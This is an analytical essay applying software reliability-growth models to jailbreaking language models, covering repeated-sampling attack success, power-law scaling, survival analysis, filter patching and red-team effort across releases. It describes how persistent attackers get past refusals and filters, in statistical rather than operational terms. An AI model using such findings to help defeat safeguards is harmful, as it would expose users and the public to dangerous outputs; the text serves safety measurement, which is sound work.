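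### One log, four forecasts

Suppose attackers spend 100 hours on one unpatched release and find one new successful prompt every hour. The prompts target 20 forbidden requests. Analysts sort the prompts into 64 pairings of request and technique, 12 techniques or 3 weaknesses. Whichever unit they choose, they record each fault only the first time it appears, which has the same effect on the calculation as repairing it immediately and perfectly.

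For a test of fixed length, the Jelinski–Moranda estimate depends only on the number of faults that appeared and the average time of their first appearance. As in the Laplace test, an early average suggests that the faults are running out.

| Unit | Faults found | Average hour of first appearance | Estimated total | Still to be found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 100 | 50.5 | unlimited | unlimited |
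| Pairing | 64 | 45.0 | 127 | 63 |
| Technique | 12 | 42.25 | 15 | 3 |
| Weakness | 3 | 7.0 | 3 | 0 |

If each prompt counts as a fault, every fault is new, so faults appear at a constant rate and the best estimate of their total number is infinite. The three weaknesses all appear within the first 16 hours and only recur in the other 84, so the growth model's estimate of the number remaining is zero. The likelihood rules out a fourth weakness, but only because the growth model assumes that it would be as easy to trigger as the other three. For the other units, the 95 percent range has no upper limit, although the 12 known techniques and 20 requests allow only 240 pairings.

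The analysts can also change the number of faults after the fact. If the 101st prompt looks unusual, they can assign it to one of the three existing weaknesses or count it as a fourth, and with so few faults that choice matters a great deal.

In a growth model, one fault should be whatever one patch removes. If a patch blocks only one wording, the developer should count prompts. If it stops a technique for every request, techniques are the better unit. The developer cannot choose the unit from the log alone, because the choice depends on how far the effect of a patch spreads.

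### Refused twenty times, then answered

Unlike an ordinary program, a chatbot usually picks each word partly at random, so it may refuse a prompt 20 times and answer it on the 21st attempt. A fault in a language model therefore has a probability p of producing a harmful answer on each attempt.

The model refuses a single attempt with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, it refuses n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success for the attacker is

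1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt at an attack succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.05, the model has a 36 percent chance of refusing 20 times in a row. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack with p = 0.01, which has about a 60 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. The average wait for a success is 1/p attempts. When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn), the exponential formula for a fault in ordinary software, with exposure measured in attempts.

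Many requests that look safe in a single test have a small chance of getting a harmful answer on each attempt. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five models without any jailbreak. When set to always choose the most probable next word, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the requests on a single attempt. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 percent of the requests and Qwen to 63.9 percent. Whether a request counts as broken therefore depends partly on how many times an attacker can send it.

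Real attempts may not be independent. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, point out that an attacker may revise a prompt after each refusal, which changes p. Their method predicts a minimum number of attempts before the first unsafe answer, at a chosen coverage level, such as 90 percent. It allows attempts on the same prompt to depend on each other, but new prompts must come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts. An attacker who switches to a new technique breaks that condition.

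### Unequal requests and the power law

Take 100 forbidden requests and one automated attack, with each round consisting of one attempt on every request. If p were 0.1 for all of them, the share still unbroken after n rounds would be 0.9ⁿ, which falls exponentially. Suppose instead that p varies between requests and follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions over numbers between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to

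p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1)

and its mean is α/(α + β). A request survives n rounds with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Multiplying the density by this probability gives the distribution of p among the requests that remain unbroken:

p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1) × (1 − p)ⁿ = p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β+n−1)

The result is another beta distribution, with β + n in place of β. Similarly, in Littlewood's model, an exposure t without failure changed the β of a gamma distribution to β + t. The beta distribution plays the same role as the gamma when exposure is counted in separate attempts.

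The unbroken requests now have an average p of α/(α + β + n), so the next round breaks that fraction of them. For large n, the fraction is close to α/n, and a quantity that loses a fraction α/n at each step shrinks in proportion to n^(−α). The exact formula for the unbroken share, with its approximation for large n, is

Γ(α+β)Γ(β+n) / [Γ(β)Γ(α+β+n)] ≈ [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] × n^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The matching formula in Littlewood's model, for the share of faults still hidden after an exposure t, is [β/(β + t)]^α, which eventually falls as t^(−α).

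With α = 0.5 and β = 4.5, the average p is still 0.1, but the requests last much longer.

| Rounds | Unbroken if every p is 0.1 | Unbroken if p varies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 55% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 20% |
| 1,000 | almost none | 6.5% |
| 10,000 | almost none | 2.1% |

Researchers saw this pattern before they could explain it. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) reported that the negative logarithm of the attack success rate, here the share of requests broken within N attempts, falls roughly as a power of N. When the success rate is near 100 percent, that logarithm nearly equals the unbroken share. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed that each individual request follows the exponential formula. They proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law if and only if the density of p near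 zero is a power of p. Other distributions besides the beta satisfy this condition, so a power law doesn't prove that the distribution is beta.

One model in their data, Llama 3 8B, did not follow the power law. The attack broke every request within the permitted number of attempts, so there were no very hard requests to slow the decline in the unbroken share. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) derives a formula for such cases. If even the safest request has some minimum chance of a harmful answer, the formula for the unbroken share includes an exponential factor, and the share eventually falls much faster than a power law.

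Some requests may never break under a given attack, in which case the unbroken share levels off above zero. Distinguishing this from a slow power-law decline takes a very long test, because a request with a one-in-a-million chance of breaking on each attempt has a 99 percent chance of remaining unbroken after 10,000 attempts.

### Repeated attacks on unchanged models

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested whether the beta distribution can forecast the results of longer attacks. They used 159 harmful requests with all twelve combinations of three automated attacks, two models and two judges (programs that decide whether an answer is harmful). For each combination they made 10,000 attempts per request, then used only 100 of them to predict the share of requests that would get a harmful answer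 within 1,000 attempts.

The beta model's average error was 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, was off by 12.04 points. If a request has no successes in 100 attempts, the simpler method sets its p to zero and predicts that no attempt will ever succeed. The beta model allows for the possibility that p is small but not zero.

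The fit was acceptable in nine of the twelve combinations, and the remaining errors tended to underestimate the risk. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack broke more requests than another on the first attempt but had broken fewer by the 15th. Its fitted α was 0.16, compared with 0.37 for the other, so in the long run halving the share of unbroken requests would take about 76 times as many attempts with it and 6.5 times as many with the other. A ranking based on single attempts would therefore mislead a developer who expects persistent attackers.

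*Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis* (Topol, 2026) treats the number of attempts until a jailbreak the way medical researchers treat survival times. Topol sent 60 harmful prompts to each of three small models, repeating each prompt word for word up to ten times. A prompt that never succeeded counted as "censored", meaning that the number of attempts it needed was known only to exceed ten.

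| Model | Unbroken after 5 attempts | Unbroken after 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 92% | 90% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 57% | 48% |
| Qwen 3 (4B) | 97% | 93% |

A log-rank test, which compares whole survival curves, found a clear difference between Phi-3 Mini and the other two models but did not detect one between Llama and Qwen. Topol also estimated the hazard, the chance that an attempt succeeds on a prompt that has survived so far. The hazard was roughly constant for Llama and Qwen but fell for Phi-3 Mini, where the first five attempts broke 43 percent of the prompts and the next five broke 16 percent of those left.

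Differences in prompt difficulty explain the fall after the early peak more simply than weakening safeguards do, because the model fails on the easy prompts first and only the hard ones remain. Topol suggests that the peak marks a window in which the model's safeguards weaken, and that resetting the conversation might help. But every attempt already started a new conversation, so the model could not have weakened or recovered between attempts.

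The judge also affects the results. Topol's judge disagreed with human labels in 17.1 percent of 749 test cases. Repeating a prompt can magnify such errors, since one false alarm is enough to mark it as broken. A judge that wrongly flags 1 percent of refusals has a 63 percent chance of flagging at least one of 100 refusals. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, 100 times each, without using a jailbreak. A check for refusal phrases counted all 50 as broken, while a language model judge counted only 25.

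A third approach estimates the number of harmful answers rather than the wait for the first one. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, gave four models about 90 risky prompts, repeating each 20 to 100 times depending on how much randomness the settings allowed. With only three attempts per prompt, all four models had looked fairly safe, scoring about 0.77 to 0.99 out of 1. With more repetition, every model failed on additional prompts. Broadwater then multiplied the average failure probability by 100,000 queries, using three definitions of failure.

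| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5,361 | 1,262 |
| Also other failures to refuse | 19,504 | 1,715 |
| Also gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 |

Gemma's failure rate is 2.5 to 11 times that of GPT-OSS, depending on the definition. The totals assume that users send the same mix of risky prompts as the test, so ordinary traffic would presumably produce far fewer failures. Broadwater warns that error ranges that assume independence will be too narrow if repeated answers are correlated.

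Repeating the same prompts more often does not show how other prompts would behave. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts in total, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely by making about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests, rather than many attempts on a few requests.

### From a small test to a large deployment

A failure that is very unlikely on any one query can still happen regularly under heavy use. If users send a million queries a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, there will be an average of one harmful answer a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to predict such failures from small tests in which they had not yet appeared (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025).

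Jones and colleagues estimate p for each query and measure how the highest values grow with the number of queries. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1 percent have a p of at least 10⁻⁴ and the top 0.1 percent have at least 10⁻³. The size of the exponent shrinks from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75, as the number of queries needed to find such a case grows tenfold. They assume that this factor stays the same for each further tenfold increase. The worst query in 10,000 should then have a p of about 10^(−2.25), or 0.6 percent, and the worst in 100,000 about 10^(−1.69), or 2 percent. In practice, they fitted the trend to the ten highest values in the test.

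They tried this on queries seeking information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the probability for the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of just the riskiest.

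Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of any harmful answer by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correcting for the difference. This method can measure probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples, but it requires access to the model's weights. Their estimates from 30 percent of the reworded requests accurately predicted the worst cases among the other 70 percent. That was a fairly easy test, because a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both groups.

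Forecasts of even smaller probabilities need a suitable scoring rule. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with probabilities from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion. Its scoring rule stays finite when a method wrongly estimates a probability of zero, and it can penalize underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

Jones and colleagues assume that queries after release come from the same distribution as the test queries. They acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model, but did not study this. Their forecasts cover more queries of the same kind to the same model.

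The other studies also describe frozen models under fixed methods of attack, and their curves are easy to mistake for reliability growth. In the example with 100 requests and varying p, nobody patches the model, and the first and tenth rounds each produce ten harmful answers on average. In the first round, all ten are to requests that had not broken before. In the tenth, eight are to requests that had already broken, and two are to new ones. A growth model fitted to the counts of newly broken requests would show rapid improvement, although the model has not changed.

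Such a test measures the failure rate of one release under one attack. Feng and colleagues caution that their fitted α and β are specific to one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests. To measure reliability growth, a developer would have to repeat the test on successive releases, which may also differ in ways unrelated to the patches.

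## What a patch does to a language model

When programmers fix the courier's pricing program, they change only a few lines of code, so the failure record still describes most of the program. A patch to a language model can be that small, or it can replace the whole model.

Developers first pretrain a base model by adjusting billions of initially random numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. They then post-train it on a much smaller set of examples, including harmful requests followed by refusals. A filter update does not change the language model. Further training adjusts the weights of the same base model. A newly pretrained model starts again from random weights, so it may share the developer's data and methods with the old model but none of its weights.

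Any of these patches might remove only the fault behind the latest jailbreak, or many related faults as well. It might also leave that fault in place, so that a reworded prompt can still trigger it, or add new faults. The Jelinski–Moranda model assumes that each patch removes only the fault behind the latest failure and adds no new ones.

### Repairs that fail or add faults

Software engineers dropped the assumption of perfect repair early on. *Selecting Best Software Reliability Growth Models* (2020) calls it unrealistic, mainly because people do the debugging. Tian gives Goel and Okumoto's correction to the Jelinski–Moranda failure rate:

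λᵢ = φ(N − p(i − 1))

Here p is the probability that a repair removes its fault, so i − 1 repairs remove an average of p(i − 1) faults. When p = 1, this is the original model. A program with 20 faults, each with a rate of 0.01 per hour, would fail 0.10 times per hour after ten perfect repairs. If 80 percent of repairs work, the average rate after ten repairs is 0.12 per hour.

A developer cannot estimate p from failure times alone. The same formula can be written as φp(N/p − (i − 1)), which describes a program with perfect repairs and N/p faults, each with a rate of φp (25 faults with a rate of 0.008 each in the example). If the share of failed repairs is steady, an analyst who assumed perfect repairs would overestimate the number of faults but still forecast the failure rate correctly. To estimate p, the developer has to check whether repaired faults cause failures again. For a language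 model, the result depends on what counts as the same fault.

Software improves more slowly when repairs add faults. *New Failure Rate Model for Iterative Software Development Life Cycle Process* (2019) includes a probability r that a repair introduces a fault. In one version of the model, the failure rate after i − 1 repairs is φ(N − (p − r)(i − 1)), where N is the initial number of faults, φ is the failure rate each fault contributes, and p is the probability that a repair removes a fault. With p = 0.8 and r = 0.3, each repair removes a net half a fault on average, so clearing 20 faults takes about 40 repairs. If r equals p, repairs don't lower the failure rate on average.

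In other models, new faults keep arriving throughout testing. One of Yamada's curves gives the expected number of failures by time t as

M(t) = a(1 − α/b)(1 − e^(−bt)) + αat

where a is the initial number of faults, b is the rate of each fault, and αa is the number of new faults per unit of time. With a = 100, b = 0.01 and α = 0.001 per hour, the failure rate starts at 1 per hour and levels off at 0.1, because from then on new faults arrive as fast as testers find them. The program has no fixed total of faults to estimate. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) goes further and assumes infinitely many faults, which it justifies by pointing to repairs that are incomplete or introduce new faults.

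All these formulas average the damage over repairs or hours, so they would describe a long series of small patches better than a single release that introduces a hundred faults at once.

### Updating a filter

Filters are the easiest part of a language model's safeguards to patch. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Rapid Response* that developers stop trying to build a filter that resists every jailbreak and instead learn to block whole classes of jailbreaks soon after seeing the first example. They tested five ways of doing this on three language models, using six attack strategies, to measure how broadly the patches worked.

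The best method retrained the filter. A second language model took one successful jailbreak from each strategy and wrote up to 1,000 similar ones aimed at other harmful requests, and the filter was trained on these. The attack success rate, here the share of attempts that got a harmful answer, fell by a factor of more than 240 for new attempts with the same strategies and more than 15 for variants absent from its training data. Adding the generated examples lowered the success rate, averaged over both kinds of attack, from 12 percent with only the original jailbreaks to about 1.3 percent with the full set.

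If a technique counts as one fault, this patch removed most of it and also made its variants less effective. But if a technique had worked 60 percent of the time before the patch, its old form would now work at most 0.25 percent of the time and a new variant up to 4 percent. At 4 percent, an attacker using the variant would need about 25 attempts on average, which is not many for a computer program.

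A simpler method, in which a language model wrote text-matching rules, also cut the success of the original strategies more than 15-fold after one example. Its performance dropped much more on the unseen variants, so a reworded prompt could often still trigger the fault.

Real attackers would respond to the new filter, whereas Peng and colleagues prepared the variants in advance. They acknowledge that attackers who know how the updates work may be able to design attacks that evade them. All five methods made the system refuse more harmless requests, though the increase was minimal for the best one. Patching after a failure does not help if the first harmful answer is enough to cause a catastrophe.

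Later work supports the case for continual updates. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that LlamaGuard-8B, an unpatched filter, blocked 72 percent of plain harmful prompts. For three jailbreak techniques new to the filter, the rates were only 50, 20 and 12 percent.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen et al., 2026) describes the patching of a commercial filter. Between April and June 2026, the Chinese company Sangfor faced 15 new threats. Some were jailbreak techniques, and others were kinds of harmful content that the filter did not recognise. An automated system closed 14 of them. It failed twice on the other one because the language models that wrote the training examples handled that kind of text poorly, so Sangfor's staff took over. With the system, a patch took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours when people did everything.

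The researchers tested six successive versions of the filter on six of the threats. They scored each version with F1, which combines the share of harmful inputs the filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect filter scores 100. The table shows four of the threats, numbered in the order Sangfor patched them. Scores in bold are from versions that included the patch for that threat.

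| Version | Threat 1 | Threat 3 | Threat 4 | Threat 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7 | 61.0 | 52.4 | 58.0 |
| After patch 1 | **96.7** | 71.3 | 58.1 | 57.4 |
| After patch 2 | **96.1** | 70.0 | 55.5 | 62.9 |
| After patch 3 | **95.6** | **99.2** | 60.0 | 64.7 |
| After patch 4 | **95.2** | **99.6** | **98.6** | 66.6 |
| After patch 5 | **96.4** | **99.2** | **99.0** | 68.7 |
| After patch 6 | **96.2** | **99.2** | **98.2** | **97.0** |

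The fixes held on Sangfor's own test sets, where no patched threat's score fell by more than 0.8 points from one version to the next. This is probably because each round trained a new filter from the same base model on the examples from all previous rounds.

The patches also affected threats they did not target. The first patch raised the score for threat 3 by ten points, although the two had little in common, and the second lowered the score for threat 4 by almost three. The fourth lowered the filter's score on one general safety benchmark by four points, but the filter regained most of that in the next round. In a growth model, these shifts would look like faults shrinking or growing without being repaired.

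Patch 5 mainly reduced false alarms. The original filter already caught 97.4 percent of the harmful inputs for threat 5, but it also blocked 66.9 percent of the harmless ones. After the patch, it caught 97.7 percent of the harmful inputs and blocked 1.7 percent of the harmless ones. This was a large improvement for customers, but it hardly changed how many attacks got through.

Sangfor's rule for releasing a new version was looser than these results, allowing a drop of up to five points on any earlier threat. For a filter with no false alarms, a drop in score from 95 to 90 would mean missing 18 percent of the harmful inputs instead of 9.5 percent, so the rule could let the failure rate for an old threat nearly double in one round.

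Some filters now receive patches for jailbreaks that nobody has tried on them. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) searches for newly published jailbreak datasets and research papers, for example weekly or monthly, and adds what it finds to the filter's reference material. This is sensible, but it breaks the link between failures and repairs that growth models rely on, because a fault can be removed before it causes a recorded failure.

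### Carried-over faults and new faults

Filter updates at least leave the language model in place. When a developer releases a new model, its failure rate has two sources:

new rate = cR + B

R is the residual failure rate of the old release, c is the share of that rate that carries over to the new one, and B is the combined rate of the faults that only the new release has. The three kinds of patch probably differ in both c and B. Most of the language model's weaknesses should survive a filter update unless the filter covers them. A newly pretrained model could in principle lose most of the old weaknesses and gain as many new ones.

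Suppose testing has proved that attackers need an average of 100 hours to find the next jailbreak in the old release, so R = 0.01 per hour. Half of that rate carries over to the new release.

| B, per hour | New rate, per hour | Average wait for a jailbreak | Average wait if R had been zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | 200 hours | there is none |
| 0.001 | 0.006 | 167 hours | 1,000 hours |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 67 hours | 100 hours |
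| 0.1 | 0.105 | 9.5 hours | 10 hours |

The old record cannot tell the developer which row applies. The faults in B did not exist in the old release, so they could neither cause a failure there nor fail to cause one. In terms of likelihood,

P(old record | R, B) = P(old record | R)

The record is equally probable whether B is zero or 0.1. Another 10,000 hours of attack on the old release would make the estimate of R more precise but leave B as uncertain as before. Even if the old release had no faults, attackers could break its successor in ten hours.

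The old record could still provide evidence about B if a developer's successive releases were similar, for instance if each had added about the same number of faults. The developer would need to measure the failure rate of every release soon after launch to establish that. Each release would provide only one observation of B, however many jailbreaks attackers had found in it.

Replaying old jailbreaks against the new release can reveal patched faults that have come back. These faults belong to B because the patches had already removed them from R. Replaying is much less likely to reveal a weakness that requires an attack nobody has written yet.

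### The same training, run again

Models trained in the same way on the same data can still have different weaknesses. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared 150 models with one billion parameters each. For each of 25 collections of pretraining data, they took three base models whose pretraining differed only in the seed, which sets the random starting weights and the order of the data. They then gave two copies of each base model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy.

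Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. Chang and colleagues recorded how often each prompt got past a model's refusals, then calculated how closely these rates agreed between pairs of models, correcting for sampling noise. They also counted how often "reliable" prompts, those that worked at least nine times in ten on one model, were just as reliable on the other model in the pair.

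| What differs between the two models | Correlation across prompts | Reliable prompts that stay reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the post-training examples | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Pretraining run | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Pretraining run and data | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Repeating the pretraining with a new seed changed the pattern of weaknesses, and changing the data as well had a much smaller additional effect. Of 91 attack templates, the same one worked best on both models in 67 percent of pairs when the post-training seed changed, but in 27 percent when the pretraining seed changed.

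Reusing the pretraining seed barely helped. When the researchers repeated one model's pretraining with the original seed, the correlation between models from different runs was only 0.844, apparently because tiny variations in the processors' calculations add up during training. A developer who repeated pretraining from the same recipe would therefore need to test the new model.

These correlations do not estimate c, because the study varied seeds and nobody trained the second model of a pair to resist the jailbreaks that had broken the first. A correlation also does not reflect the overall failure rate. Suppose three prompts work 80, 40 and 10 percent of the time on an old model. If a new model halves all three rates, c is 0.5 but the correlation is exactly 1. The correlation is also 1 if the new model is less safe because all three rates rise by ten percentage points.

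Chang and colleagues also measured something closer to carry-over. They took the tenth of prompts that broke one model most often and tried them on its counterpart from another pretraining run, where they worked 93 percent as often. The different pretraining run changed the ranking of attacks but gave little protection against the strongest ones. Again, though, neither model had been patched.

The figure of 0.984 is also weak evidence about further training as a patch, because the two models trained on the same safety examples in a different order. Further training on new examples might rearrange a model's weaknesses much more. On one dataset, the researchers replaced the safety examples with others, and models from the same pretraining run again agreed more closely than models from different runs. But both models in each pair had trained on the same replacement examples.

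The effect of further training may also depend on small differences in the base model. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares branches of one pretraining run that differ only in the last stretch of text they learned from. According to Chang and colleagues' summary, the branches refused alike after the first stage of post-training but differently after the next, even though that stage was the same for every branch. A patch that worked on one version of a model might therefore weaken refusals in a closely related one.

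Chang and colleagues studied small models, so the size of these effects in commercial systems is unknown. Their automatic judge also missed many refusals. It put the average success rate at 53 percent, but a correction based on an audit of its labels lowered that to 28 percent. Human labels on four of the models still showed closer agreement within a pretraining run than between runs.

### Three Anthropic models under the same attacks

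The best available comparison for commercial models is *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a report from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I). It covers three Anthropic releases, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, each tested with two automated attacks on 7,826 harmful requests. One attack searches for a working prompt over several steps, adapting to the model's answers, and the other makes a single attempt at persuasion. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

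| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, both attacks | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Single persuasion attempt | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Attempts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Adaptive search, replies only | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, replies only | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Fable 5 was about twice as resistant as Opus 4.8, but Fable 5.1 was less resistant than either. A growth curve fitted to the first two releases would have predicted a further improvement.

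The three models were weak in mostly different categories. On requests to develop software exploits, the attacks succeeded 21.9 percent of the time against Opus 4.8 and never against either Fable model. Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation, where 45.6 percent of attacks succeeded. Fable 5, the most resistant model overall, was the worst of the three on misinformation, at 21.7 percent. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the success rate of adaptive search fell from 10.2 to 5.5 percent on child-safety requests but rose in most other categories. Anthropic may well have fixed a serious weakness in the same release that introduced others.

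If the attacks on the two Fable models were equally strong, the persuasion results set a minimum for B. Fable 5's failure rate was 0.42 percent, so at most 0.42 percentage points of Fable 5.1's rate could have carried over. The other 7.21 points, about 94 percent of Fable 5.1's persuasion failures, would have to be new.

But the attacks may not have been equally strong. Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two, using a newer language model to write the attacks. Franco argues that a better attacker should have raised all success rates, whereas child-safety failures fell and the increase was much larger for persuasion than for search. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because a persuasion attempt cannot be retried and so its success may depend especially heavily on how well the attacker writes. Attacking Fable 5 again with the newer attacker would answer the question,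 but Franco had not done so.

Part of the difference under adaptive search also comes from how often the models reply. Fable 5 gave no answer to 44 percent of attempts, and an empty answer cannot be harmful. When Franco counted only attempts that got a reply, Fable 5 was hardly more resistant to search than Opus 4.8, though the persuasion gap remained. The ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 also depends on how many of the judges' five votes are needed for a success. Opus 4.8 comes out worse if one or two are enough. Fable 5 comes out best under every voting rule.

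### Newer models are safer on average

Broader comparisons mostly show improvement. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 published jailbreak methods on four Llama models and eight GPT models. Success rates mostly fell from older to newer models, most clearly within each family. An attack counted as successful only if the model gave a complete answer to the original harmful question. The full evaluation method agreed with human labels on 97 percent of 330 difficult cases, and the smaller version used to compare the models agreed on 95 percent.

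This result and Franco's can both be right. *JailMeter* describes a trend over many releases, and a trend can fall even when some releases go against it. Developers of the newer models also had time to train against methods that were already public. Success rates for known methods therefore mainly show how well developers have dealt with old weaknesses, and would not reveal new ones that these methods do not exploit. Huang and colleagues found that some smaller models resisted attacks because they could not follow the complicated instructions. A more capable successor might lose that accidental protection.

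*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found a similar trend in a different setting. Across 72 models, newer models tended to have lower rates of safety violations, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between release date and violation rate. The trend is strong but has many exceptions. If the data follow a normal distribution, the newer of two randomly chosen models would be less safe about 28 percent of the time.

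A model's weaknesses can also change while the attack success rate stays flat. In *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), fixed single-message attacks succeeded 10.7 percent of the time against Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 11.3 percent against Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper suggests that the rate has reached a floor. The newer model may have kept nearly all the old weaknesses or replaced most of them with others, and the two rates are equally consistent with either. Researchers would have to compare the results prompt by prompt to tell which happened.

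In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) made a detailed comparison of this kind for a different type of failure, security flaws in code written by language models. They had 32 models from seven families write 380,800 programs and ran each program against an input designed to exploit a particular weakness. In every family, the newest model wrote more code that worked and was secure than the first model did.

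Individual weaknesses nevertheless came back. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost stopped writing code that runs an attacker's text as a command, but Gemini 3.1 Pro started again. OpenAI's GPT-4o never made a certain memory error in the tests, but its newest tested models did. GPT-5.6 Luna was less secure than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, on most of the 16 most common types of weakness. An overall score would not show many of these reversals, so Santos de Moura and colleagues advise developers to repeat their security checks whenever they change models.

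The researchers traced one reversal to its cause. In a task that involved searching text, earlier models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote a plain search. The newest ones treated the user's search term as a regular expression, a small pattern language. This more sophisticated code made the search more flexible, but it also let an attacker submit a pattern that ties up the computer. Nobody could have found that flaw by testing the older programs, because a plain search does not have it.

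## Effort spent and jailbreaks found across releases

A new release can have new flaws, which attackers can find only by attacking that release. To learn whether jailbreaks are getting harder to find, a developer therefore needs to know how much effort attackers spent on each release and how many jailbreaks they found, counted the same way each time. Few such figures are public, and most come from one government institute and two companies.

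The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers two years of the institute's tests. AISI is a government body whose experts try to jailbreak AI models in cooperation with the companies that make them. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two competitions in which outsiders attacked a Claude model protected by new filters. Anthropic later tested the next generation of those filters. The other figures come from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). System cards are safety reports that companies publish with new models.

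| System | Date | Attackers | Effort | What counted as success | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leading model | 2024–25 | AISI expert | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak for biological misuse | 1, already public |
| A leading model released six months later | 2024–25 | AISI expert | Over 7 hours | Universal jailbreak for biological misuse | 1, new |
| Claude with prototype filters | Before February 2025 | 183 outsiders | Over 3,000 hours | One jailbreak that works on all ten questions | 0 |
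| Claude with updated filters | February 2025 | 339 outsiders | About 3,700 hours, over 300,000 chats | One jailbreak that works on all eight questions | 1 |
| Claude with next-generation filters | 2026 | Red-teamers | Over 1,700 hours, 198,000 attempts | Universal jailbreak | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | AISI experts | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak for cyberattack requests | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Automated attackers | 200,000 GPU-hours for one part | New jailbreak techniques | Some, number not given |
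| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Four private organisations | Not given | Jailbreak that meets OpenAI's severity criteria | 0 |

Red-teamers are people who attack a system to test it. A GPU-hour is an hour of work by one AI chip, here an Nvidia A100 or its equivalent.

### Anthropic's competitions

In the first competition, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Participants averaged about 16 hours each over two months, and nobody succeeded. The prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost a lot to run, so Anthropic built a more practical version and opened it to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Four participants got answers to all eight, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total. It judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. Anthropic later attributed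 the universal jailbreak to the bounty programme, but had originally reported it as a result of the public challenge.

The failure rate may be above zero even if attackers find no universal jailbreaks in 3,000 hours. If they find them at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of finding none in that time is e^(−3,000λ). This chance falls to 5 percent at λ = 0.001, so 0.001 is the 95 percent upper limit on the rate. If they find one in 3,700 hours, the usual 95 percent Poisson interval for the rate is 0.000007 to 0.0015 per hour.

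| Filters | Hours | Universal jailbreaks | 95% range, per 1,000 hours | Average wait this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 3,000 | 0 | 0 to 1.0 | At least 1,000 hours |
| Updated | 3,700 | 1 | 0.007 to 1.5 | 660 to 146,000 hours |
| Next-generation | 1,700 | 0 | 0 to 1.8 | At least 570 hours |

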